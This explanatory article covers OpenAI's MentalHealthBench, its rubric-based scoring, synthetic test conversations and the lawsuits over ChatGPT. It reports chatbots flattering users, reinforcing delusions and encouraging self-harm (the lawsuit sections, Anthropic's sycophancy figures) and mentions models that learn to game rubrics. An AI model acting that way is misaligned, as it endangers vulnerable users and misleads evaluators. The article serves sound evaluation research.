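# MentalHealthBench: OpenAI's test of how AI models handle mental health conversations

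## What MentalHealthBench is and why OpenAI made it

MentalHealthBench tests how AI models reply to people who talk to them about their own or someone else's mental health. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it on 23 September 2026, along with a paper about it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as an open benchmark, meant as a shared resource.

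OpenAI built the test to measure both whether a reply is helpful and whether it is safe. A reply can be one without the other. A chatbot that gave out a crisis line number whenever someone mentioned a bad week would rarely do anything dangerous, but it would be nearly useless to someone who wanted help writing to a sister after a quarrel. A warm, fluent and practical reply can still do harm if the person is in danger and the model misses it.

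A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Sums and multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a reply to a worried parent has no answer key. People usually score such replies with a rubric, a list of criteria that applies to one test conversation. Each criterion is a statement about the reply that is either met or not met.

In an invented example, a woman writes that her brother has lost his job and stopped answering her calls. One criterion might add points if the reply includes a concrete way to reach him, and another if it includes a question about whether she has seen any sign that he is in danger. A third might subtract points if the reply states that he is clinically depressed, based on only two sentences. A criterion's weight is the number of points it adds or subtracts.

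Testing ten models on a thousand conversations produces ten thousand replies, each of which has to be checked against a list of criteria, and clinicians' time is expensive. Benchmark makers therefore tend to use a grader, an AI model that checks each reply against every criterion in the rubric. This makes a test cheap to repeat, but the grader may not interpret a reply the way a clinician would.

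Real conversations about mental health are also hard to use in tests because they are so private. Many tests instead use synthetic conversations, which a model writes without a real user. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, adds that this lets researchers look for dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone in crisis to it. But synthetic conversations are less realistic, since an invented person may explain a problem more clearly and give plainer warning signs than a real one would.

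### The gap OpenAI wanted to fill

Many mental health tests for AI already existed by September 2026. OpenAI justified adding another by arguing that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, for understandable safety reasons, and had measured success with broad criteria set in advance. As a result, it said, nobody knew much about how models perform across the full range of mental health conversations. OpenAI's examples of what people bring to a chatbot are ordinary: a difficult relationship, everyday stress, supporting someone they care about, or deciding how to approach a hard situation. These conversations call for accuracy, practical judgment and respect for people's right to make their own choices.

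The complaint about broad criteria is separate from the one about emergencies. Test makers like criteria such as "the reply is empathetic" because they fit every conversation. But detecting that a reply recommended something the user had just described trying without success requires a criterion written for that conversation.

Other tests published around the same time support OpenAI's point about emergencies. Three weeks before MentalHealthBench was released, Transluce published a large evaluation that used simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). It scored the models on the same 14 behaviours throughout. *K-Bench* (2026), published in September, covers suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. It lists VERA-MH, a test of simulated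 conversations about suicide risk, among its predecessors.

One exception, described in USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, was a study that took 100 real questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users, and had 100 mental health professionals grade the AI replies for safety and quality. OpenAI's own earlier benchmark for general health, HealthBench, also contains 610 conversations relevant to mental health, about an eighth of the total, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). But nobody had labelled them as such, so clinicians had to pick them out before anyone could compute a separate mental health score. OpenAI's claim about "most" evaluations therefore looks fair, though it doesn't apply to all of them.

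### The October 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some of the best support for widening the test. Its figures suggest that emergencies make up a very small share of what people write to ChatGPT. OpenAI had published them eleven months earlier, on 27 October 2025, to explain a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.

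More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 clinicians, helped with that update. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, while others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI concentrated on three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. It used "emotional reliance" to mean an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, obligations or well-being. For each area, the company wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. It then trained the model accordingly and measured again.

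The results look like this. All the usage shares are estimates from October 2025.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as clinicians judged them, against the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
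| Replies passing OpenAI's automated test, August version to October version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The 0.15% for suicide refers to users whose conversations in a given week contained explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The 0.07% for psychosis and mania was more than half a million. The groups overlap, since one person can show signs of several problems.

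By September 2026 OpenAI was counting more than one billion weekly users. Multiplying the old percentages by the new total would be guesswork. OpenAI warned at the time that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and it has replaced the underlying model several times since.

The estimates are rough even for October 2025 because they measure rare events, a problem OpenAI compared to screening for rare diseases. If 700 in a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found all 700 but raised a false alarm for one in a thousand of the others would also flag about 1,000 people wrongly. It would count about 1,700 people, well over twice the true number. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people in trouble. The percentages therefore show little more than orders of magnitude.

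OpenAI's main claim for the update was that undesired replies had fallen by 65% to 80%. A reply counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own taxonomies. The percentages are estimates from real use of ChatGPT, with the version of 15 August 2025 as the baseline. For self-harm and suicide, the fall reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, which matters to users because a 65% drop could be from one reply in ten to about one in thirty, or from one in a thousand to about one in three thousand.

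Clinicians found a smaller improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. Still, the clinicians' figures are probably stronger evidence because trained people read the actual replies, although they did so as part of OpenAI's own project.

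The automated tests show the largest change, but they also need the most careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety document, explains that an AI grader checked each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new, and OpenAI had built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies.

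That choice makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose a model fails one conversation in ten, roughly at random. If a developer builds a test from those failures, the model's score on it starts at zero. The same model, run again unchanged, will pass about 90% of them. Some of the jump from 27% to 92% is probably due to this effect, and the published numbers do not show how much. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent average use. On the addendum's two self-harm tests, which were older, scores rose modestly, from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions.

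A reply passed these tests if it contained nothing disallowed, so a vague reply that only steered the user towards a professional could pass every time. MentalHealthBench addresses this limitation by also assessing helpfulness.

The update also showed that when several clinicians judged whether the same reply was desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Any benchmark in this field has to deal with this disagreement, because results based on one clinician's judgment would depend to a fair extent on which clinician was chosen.

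OpenAI added the mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard pre-release checks with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It soon added MentalHealthBench too. The benchmark has its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, two weeks after the benchmark's release, and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October. Both documents list it next to a separate set of mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, in which an AI model plays the person seeking help.

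### The lawsuits

OpenAI did this work while a growing number of people were suing it over what ChatGPT had allegedly told them or their relatives. On 6 November 2025, ten days after the company described its update, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. The claims included wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reported roughly a dozen such cases by April 2026. Many of the plaintiffs also accused the company of squeezing months of safety testing into a week to launch ahead of Google.

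In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. That month, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September, the same month MentalHealthBench came out. The timing is weak grounds for suspecting OpenAI's motives, because the company had been working with clinicians on these problems for at least a year and the gap in existing tests was real.

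On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They had coordinated, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want court orders forcing changes to the product, along with civil penalties and damages.

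Much of this overlaps with the three areas of the October 2025 update. But the legal case rests on consumer protection law, so it depends partly on whether OpenAI misled the public about risks it knew of, which benchmark scores can't settle.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company conceded that no system can be perfect and promised to keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In October 2026, OpenAI defended itself with usage figures, which Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers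 who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average could still include a small number of teenagers who spend hours in conversation with it, and the suits are mostly about them.

California, OpenAI's home state, followed with a lawsuit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (17 November 2026) reported that the state's attorney general called the company a "public nuisance" and accused it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

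## The test conversations

MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short item that the Chinese technology site DoNews ran the day after the release. The item lists three severity levels (non-acute, high-risk and emergency) and four groups of users, including adolescents, adults and caregivers. An AI model wrote the item, and DoNews offers it for reference only. Its count of more than 80 licensed experts matches OpenAI's, but its other figures, including the 22 countries it says the experts came from, deserve more caution than numbers taken directly from OpenAI. If the total is right, MentalHealthBench has about twice as many conversations as *HealthBench-Psych*, for which clinicians picked 610 from the older HealthBench.

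A severity level describes how urgent the user's situation is. The following examples are invented. A non-acute conversation might involve a student who dreads going home for the holidays. In a high-risk one, a man might mention that he has barely slept for weeks and can't picture next year, with no sign that he is in immediate danger. An emergency might begin with a woman writing that her husband has locked himself in a room and is saying goodbye to people.

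Mixing the levels changes which behaviour scores well. A model that told every user to call for help at once would do well on a test made up only of emergencies, but it would serve the student badly. The patient, exploratory reply that suits the student could delay the urgent help the woman needs.

The user groups raise their own difficulties. When a caregiver writes about someone else, the model has to rely on the caregiver's account of that person's state, and a good reply may have to consider the needs of both. Adolescents often depend on the adults they are writing about, so "talk to your parents" is bad advice for a few of them, though sensible for many. Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern teenagers, which is a good reason to include them in the test.

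Covering 19 languages also raises problems that an English test can miss. Crisis lines differ by country, and a person writing in Spanish could be in Madrid, Lima or Chicago. People in many cultures describe distress as physical symptoms, such as a tight chest or constant tiredness, and may never use a word like "depressed".

But covering so many categories leaves few conversations in each. DoNews gave only totals, but if OpenAI divided the conversations equally, each language would have about 64. If every conversation were scored pass or fail and a model passed half of them, the 95% margin of error would be around ±12 percentage points for a single language, compared with about ±3 for the whole set. Dividing further by severity level and user group would give 228 combinations, with roughly five conversations in each. The whole set has plenty of conversations to show whether a model does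 worse in emergencies generally, but five are far too few to support a claim about how it treats teenagers in emergencies in one particular language.

### Writing conversations without exposing users

DoNews reported that OpenAI used privacy-protecting technology to generate the conversations, but did not name the technique. Developers can choose from several such techniques, and some protect people much better than others.

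The crudest method is to take a real conversation and delete the names, places and dates, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Anyone from a small town could recognise a local nurse whose brother died in a well-known accident, even without her name. It is safer to have a model read many conversations, record only what they have in common, and write new ones from those notes. As long as the notes contain nothing specific to one person, the new conversations should not reproduce any individual's story. A developer can also start with topics that clinicians propose and use no user data. That is the most private method, but the test then depends on what clinicians expect people to tell a chatbot, which may differ from what people really tell it.

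Transluce's August 2026 evaluation shows how developers can use real conversations in testing without handing them over. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scanned their users' chats over a set period. They sent Transluce anonymised patterns from the chats but not the chats themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to talk more like real people. With the results, it released MHUsage, a privacy-preserving dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

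This gave Transluce information that outside researchers rarely get, but two of the companies being evaluated did the scanning. Any scan for mental health conversations will probably find the explicit ones most easily, so users who only hint at what is wrong may be under-represented in the patterns too. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies and a detailed disclosure of its working conditions, so readers can at least judge how independent the work was.

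### What people bring to chatbots

OpenAI's case for the benchmark depends on the claim that most of these conversations are fairly ordinary, and Anthropic's research on Claude supports that claim. In a 2025 study of conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, Anthropic found that people brought a wide range of concerns. Emotional conversations made up a relatively small fraction of use. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations, so Anthropic excluded it from the rest of the analysis.

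Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026 with a study of people asking Claude for personal guidance. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* gives the main proportions:

| Subject of the request | Share of guidance conversations |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% |
| Professional and career development | 26% |
| Relationships | 12% |
| Personal finance | 11% |

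These shares cover all guidance, including questions about medication doses, immigration and credit card debt, so they aren't a breakdown of mental health use. They do suggest that people often present their troubles as practical problems. Someone who asks how to deal with a debt collector may also be lying awake every night, and a test limited to conversations with clinical vocabulary would miss that person.

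Some users told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not afford professional help. A reply that only recommends a therapist would not help them, so a realistic set of test conversations needs to include users with constraints like this.

Real conversations are also hard to categorize. Anthropic reported that people checking the topic labels for the 2025 study struggled to agree exactly, because users wove several subjects together. In its example, a conversation about a difficult situation at work could include advice on handling a colleague, coaching for a promotion and a discussion of burnout serious enough to concern a clinician. The severity can also change halfway through. A synthetic conversation that starts from one topic and one severity level may be much tidier, unless its makers deliberately include such shifts.

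In the guidance study, users also pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, more often than on any other subject. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall, and when Anthropic looked into why, pushback was one of two patterns that stood out. A synthetic user who politely accepts the first suggestion doesn't put this pressure on a model, so the model may look steadier than it is.

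The number of conversations that count as being about mental health depends on how researchers define the subject. epocrates, a medical information service, summarised a study of WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers had an AI model score each conversation on how central mental health was to it, whether the user wanted help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress seemed. A broad definition added many conversations that touched on mental health without focusing on an identifiable person or asking for guidance.

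The model that scored the conversations also made errors. In a check against 370 conversations labelled by people, it found 87% of the relevant ones and correctly dismissed 95% of the others, but about one in three of those it flagged was a false alarm. WildChat also includes only conversations that users agreed to make public, and someone in serious distress may be less likely to agree. So there is no agreed definition of "the full range of mental health conversations" for a benchmark to match.

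A benchmark that copied real use would also contain almost no emergencies. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages involve self-harm or suicide, so a random sample of 1,215 messages would contain fewer than one on average. Even among conversations about mental health, urgent ones are probably so uncommon that a test has to include more than their natural share to measure how models handle them.

A model's average score depends on the mix of severity levels that the test's makers chose. Suppose a model passes 80% of non-acute conversations and 40% of emergencies. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model averages 60%. If emergencies are 1% of the test, the same model averages 79.6%, and its failures in emergencies barely lower the average. Both averages are correct, but the scores for each severity level are a better guide to what a particular user can expect.

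### What synthetic conversations gain and lose

Besides protecting privacy, synthetic conversations let developers include rare situations without waiting for enough people to suffer through them.

Synthetic conversations also let developers test every model with the same user and the same problem. Transluce points out that no two real users have the same conversation, so differences between models in real use may come from differences between their users. Developers can change one detail, such as the user's age, and see whether the reply changes. If a conversation leaks into a model's training data, they can write a new one.

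The objection to all this control is that it may make the conversations less realistic. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* criticises existing benchmarks for relying on synthetic or weakly validated data and for reducing counselling to isolated questions or single turns. According to the paper, such tests may overestimate what models can do and hide failures that matter for safety.

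This is probably most a problem for vague disclosures. If a developer asks a model to write a conversation with someone at high risk, the model is likely to make the risk obvious, since a reader who couldn't see it would think the conversation had failed. But real people often mention the thing that matters in passing, joke about it, or spend twenty minutes on something else first.

Some evidence suggests that this affects the results. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design role plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long. It also tested whether models could spot disordered eating behind talk of dieting, discipline or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Transluce found a related weakness in requests that look like ordinary tasks. Most models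 were too willing to help with fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test in which users state their troubles plainly would miss both problems and make the models look better than they are.

Synthetic users may also write too well. People in distress make typing errors, use slang, leave sentences unfinished and send several short messages in a row. In languages other than English, the synthetic text may be grammatical but sound translated and reflect an American idea of therapy. The more than 80 experts from 22 countries should help with this, although there are only about four per country on average.

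Long chat histories take far more work to write convincingly than single exchanges, and clinicians need much longer to check them. A person may have talked to a chatbot every night for months, and the warning sign may be a change in how they sound over that time. Models may also reply better to text written by a closely related model, though this has not been tested. If they do, the test would favour the company whose model wrote it.

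Developers can measure some of the ways simulated patients differ from real ones. *MINDEVAL* (2025), a benchmark from the health company Sword Health, gives each simulated patient a background, a personality and a goal for the conversation. Its developers compared the patients' text with text written by people. Transluce combined human labelling and automated checks with the anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic. These checks are useful, but they are better at detecting unrealistic vocabulary than unrealistic behaviour. A simulated patient could match real patients in sentence length and word choice and still reveal too much too soon.

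The alternative is to use words that real people wrote. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, assembled a benchmark called MentalBench-100k from authentic therapeutic conversations and paired each one with nine replies from AI models. The study of questions from the CounselChat forum took the same approach on a smaller scale. The options look like this:

| Test | Where the user's words come from | Size |
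|---|---|---|
| MentalHealthBench, according to DoNews | An AI model | 1,215 conversations |
| Transluce's evaluation | AI models playing 157 simulated users | More than 50,000 conversations |
| Mpathic's suicide test, according to Axios | Role plays that clinicians designed | 300 role plays |
| MentalBench-100k, from Badawi and colleagues | Real single-session conversations | 10,000 conversations |
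| The CounselChat study, according to USC Viterbi | Anonymous users of a public forum | 100 questions |

Real text also isn't quite like what people type to a chatbot in private. People who post on public forums have usually written their question for strangers and filled in the background, and people in counselling sessions are talking to someone whose job is to draw them out. Transcripts from people who came forward after a chatbot harmed them are closer, but they come from a small group whose conversations went badly wrong. Synthetic conversations are probably good enough for everyday worries, where people tend to say what they want. They are weakest at representing people who haven't yet decided whether to tell anyone about their problem.

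## The scoring criteria and how they add up

The experts' judgement affects a model's score through the criteria. DoNews reported that MentalHealthBench has 5,262 weighted criteria, but this figure needs the same caution as the others in its report.

If the total is right, there are on average 4.3 criteria per conversation and about 66 per expert. A total that large suggests that the experts wrote most criteria for particular conversations, since a single list used for every conversation would need a few dozen at most. That would fit OpenAI's criticism of the "broad, predefined criteria" in other tests.

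The closest precedent is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, and that each conversation has its own physician-written rubric. The physicians covered 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025). The HealthBench paper, by Arora and colleagues (2025), reports 48,562 criteria across all the rubrics.

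| | HealthBench | MentalHealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All of health | Mental health |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 1,215 (DoNews) |
| Experts | 262 physicians | More than 80 licensed mental health experts |
| Countries | 60 | 22 (DoNews) |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 5,262 (DoNews) |
| Criteria per conversation, on average | 9.7 | 4.3 |

MentalHealthBench and HealthBench share a basic design: experts from many countries supply weighted criteria for simulated conversations. MentalHealthBench differs most clearly in its narrower subject, specialist panel and shorter rubrics. With 4.3 equally weighted criteria, a single verdict would change a conversation's score by about 23 percentage points, compared with about 10 in HealthBench. One doubtful criterion therefore affects the score more in a short rubric, although much of this effect evens out over 1,215 conversations.

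Readers need to know which formula OpenAI used to interpret a MentalHealthBench score, because test makers can combine weights in several ways. HealthBench's formula is a good place to start because it is simple and other researchers have reproduced it.

### HealthBench's scoring rule

HealthBench's grader sees the whole conversation and one criterion at a time. It writes a short explanation and then answers true or false. *HealthBench-Psych* reprints the grader's instructions, which say to answer false if the reply misses any part of a criterion. For example, a reply that asks about suicide but gives no crisis line would earn no points from a criterion that requires both. If a criterion lists examples after words like "such as", the reply does not need to include all of them.

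For criteria with negative weights, the grader answers "true" if the fault is present, so a good reply gets "false". One fault listed in the instructions is "Is overly verbose". Criteria like this are useful because a model could otherwise score well by including everything it could think of to meet the positive criteria.

Weights run from −10 to +10, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which applied the benchmark to a medical assistant. The score for one reply is:

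score = (sum of the weights of every criterion the reply meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights in the rubric)

A reply that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper about models that learn to game rubrics, gives the same rule.

Dividing by the positive weights makes every conversation count equally, however many points its rubric contains. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, instead pools the points from its open-ended questions, so a question with more points available has more influence on the result. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, the weights in a single rubric add up to between 25 and 291. Pooling the points there could make one conversation count nearly 12 times as much as another.

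A reply that commits a serious fault and does little right can score below zero, and descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to average negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to zero before averaging. *HealthBench-Psych*, which used OpenAI's own scoring code, averages first and limits only the final figure to between 0 and 1. If a model scores 0.8 in one conversation and −0.4 in another, the first method gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.2.

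The second method penalizes harmful replies more because they cancel out credit from other conversations. It can also produce odd scores at the bottom of a ranking. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo scored exactly zero, with a margin of error of zero, on the 119 hardest mental health conversations in HealthBench, probably because its average was negative and the code raised it to zero.

### A worked example

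In this invented conversation, a father writes that his 19-year-old daughter has dropped out of college and spends most of the day in bed. Last night she said the family would be better off without her. He wants to know how to persuade her to re-enrol. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells him to ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide | +8 |
| Suggests a way to start the conversation without mentioning college | +5 |
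| Suggests where he can find support for himself | +3 |
| Tells him that his pressure caused her condition | −6 |

The positive weights add up to 16. If a model tells the father to ask about suicide and suggests a support group for parents, but also blames him for what has happened, it earns 8 + 3 − 6 = 5 points under HealthBench's rule and scores 5/16, or 0.31.

Another model's reply includes a kind way to start the conversation and the support group, and it blames nobody. But it treats the daughter's remark as a figure of speech and never mentions suicide. It earns 5 + 3 = 8 out of 16 points, a score of 0.50.

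The second reply scores much higher, even though it leaves the father unaware that his daughter may be in danger. Many clinicians would probably choose the first, because it tells him what to ask her tonight, although it also blames him, which is cruel and might make him stop reading.

In this example, giving the safety criterion more weight doesn't fix the problem, because HealthBench's maximum weight is 10. If the criterion's weight is w, the first reply scores (w − 3)/(w + 8) and the second scores 8/(w + 8), so the first scores higher only when w is greater than 11. At a weight of 10, the second reply, which misses the danger, still scores higher, with 0.44 against 0.39.

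A curt reply that told the father to ask about suicide and did nothing else would also earn 8 points, or 0.50. The two replies have opposite strengths, but a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell which one the model had written.

Averaging over conversations hides even more. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a general version of this for software that reads financial documents. The proof applies to any weighted average of several scores between 0 and 1, where the weights are positive and add up to 1 and one of the scores is critical. System A gets 0 on the critical item and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 minus the critical item's weight. System B gets the same score on every item. If that score is above 0 but below A's average, A ranks higher despite failing the critical item completely.

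For example, if the critical item has a weight of 0.2, A averages 0.8 and beats a system that scores 0.7 throughout. Increasing the weight makes this harder, but rules it out only if the critical item takes all the weight and the other items stop counting. The paper concludes that an average can rank systems that have already met a safety requirement, but can't show that they meet it.

### Keeping serious failures visible

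Several other benchmarks have safeguards against this. *GAPS* (2025), which tests AI systems on clinical questions, uses almost the same formula as HealthBench but sets the whole score to zero if the reply contains any critical error. In *MoveBench*, three AI graders vote on separate safety criteria, and the result can override the points a reply has earned. *MoveBench* also recommends reporting how often the override applies.

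A gentler approach is to leave the score unchanged and list critical failures next to it. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this for AI explanations of health checkup results, so that an average doesn't hide disqualifying errors.

These safeguards are better at catching harmful statements than omissions, though in mental health conversations the omission is often the dangerous part. If *GAPS*'s rule applied to the invented example and the clinicians had classed blaming the father as critical, the first reply would fall to zero. The second would keep its 0.50, because never mentioning suicide is only a missed positive criterion. The health checkup rubric has a similar limitation because its medical safety score covers harmful statements, while omissions count under accuracy, grounding and usefulness.

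Rubric writers can deal with this by adding a criterion that subtracts points for the omission. HealthBench's grader instructions allow for such criteria and give "fails to give the user accurate information" as an example. Adding "Fails to raise the possibility of suicide" to the invented rubric, with a weight of −8, would lower the second reply's score to 0/16 and leave the first reply's at 0.31. The rubric would then count the same lapse twice, which seems reasonable for something this serious.

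With an override, a good reply also loses its whole score if the grader wrongly detects a critical error, so overrides need a more reliable grader than an ordinary average does. Using three graders, as *MoveBench* does, should reduce such mistakes if the graders don't all make the same ones. Listing the failures separately is probably better for most purposes, since readers can inspect them and decide how much they matter.

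### How much the weights matter

The exact weights sometimes make little difference. The health checkup rubric has seven parts, and numerical accuracy and medical safety each count 1.25 times as much as the others. When its makers weighted all seven equally, the differences between systems stayed nearly the same, and a typical answer's score changed by 0.009 on a scale of 0 to 2. But the original weights were already nearly equal, so this is weak evidence about a rubric whose weights run from −10 to +10.

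In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that the models' rankings changed with the choice of weights. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, counting desirable and undesirable behaviours separately. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart on being helpful, but 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm.

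That gap suggests that the penalties in a rubric can account for much of the difference between models' scores. Suppose one model shows 75% of the desirable behaviours and avoids 50% of the undesirable ones, while another shows 65% and avoids 75%. If the two halves count equally, the second model wins by 70 to 62.5. If helpfulness counts three times as much as avoiding harm, the first wins by 68.75 to 67.5. Neither weighting is a statistical mistake. Choosing between them is a value judgement about how much help is worth how much harm, though experts on the subject are probably the right people to make it.

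Weights can also be hard to compare between conversations. *DistressBench* uses a scale from 1 to 20, where 20 marks the most important criterion in that scenario. A weight only shows how a criterion ranks within its own rubric, so a failure weighted 15 in a conversation about exam stress may be less serious than one weighted 15 in an emergency. The clinicians also used low weights sparingly, giving 87% of criteria a weight above 5.

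### Criteria for one conversation or for all of them

A criterion written for one conversation can name the behaviour that matters there, which is its main advantage. A grader needs little interpretation to apply "Tells him to ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide", but has to decide what an appropriate response would be to apply "responds appropriately to risk". General criteria often need a rating scale as well. *MINDEVAL*, for instance, rates conversations out of 6 on five general qualities, and the difference between a 3 and a 4 depends heavily on who is rating.

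Specific criteria also make a low score easier to investigate. A developer can see that the model missed the daughter's remark, which is much more useful than knowing that it got 3 out of 6 for clinical skill.

But the criteria take a lot of work to write. *DistressBench* has about 6,900, and to save time, an AI model wrote first drafts for clinicians to review. The editing record suggests that the clinicians didn't just approve whatever the model wrote. Only 531 of the 4,613 drafted criteria survived word for word, and the clinicians added 1,731 of their own. The additions are the stronger evidence, because the count of edited drafts doesn't separate small wording changes from changes in meaning. Clinicians added at least one criterion in 69% of the conversations, so the model's draft had usually left out something they cared about.

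A specific rubric can also give a low score to a good reply that its writers didn't anticipate. In the invented example, a model might first ask the father where his daughter is now and whether anyone is with her. An experienced crisis worker might do the same, but the reply would score zero because it meets none of the four criteria. Longer rubrics reduce this problem, as do criteria that describe what a reply should achieve without specifying how.

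General criteria are easier for researchers to test thoroughly. HealthBench includes 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that physicians have supplied 60,896 labels for them. That is about 1,800 labels per criterion, enough to show which criteria physicians interpret consistently. It would be too expensive to collect that many labels for each of tens of thousands of criteria that apply to only one conversation.

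Shared criteria also let researchers directly measure, for example, how often a model fails to ask about suicide, which they can't do with a collection of unrelated rubrics. *DistressBench* partly addresses this by tagging each specific criterion with one of seven dimensions and publishing a score for each dimension. A combination of shared and specific criteria seems best for a test that covers everything from everyday stress to emergencies.

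### When clinicians disagree

The scoring assumes that experts can agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but how good that is depends on how many replies were bad. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would still agree 68% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in therapists' training. If a user writes "I ruin everything I touch", a cognitive behavioural therapist may want the reply to help them test that belief against the evidence. A person-centred therapist may see this as arguing with someone who needs to be heard first, and a family therapist may want to know who else thinks so. All three approaches are respectable, but a rubric that rewards one may penalise the others.

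Clinicians may also score differently because of culture. Suppose a 30-year-old woman asks how to tell her parents she is moving out. One clinician may give points for helping her set boundaries, while another, who works where several generations usually live together, may think the same advice takes too little account of what she could lose. Clinicians can also disagree about emergencies, because attempting suicide is still a crime in some countries and advice to call the police could expose a person to prosecution. A panel from 22 countries is more likely to notice such problems than one from a single country, but its members will also disagree more.

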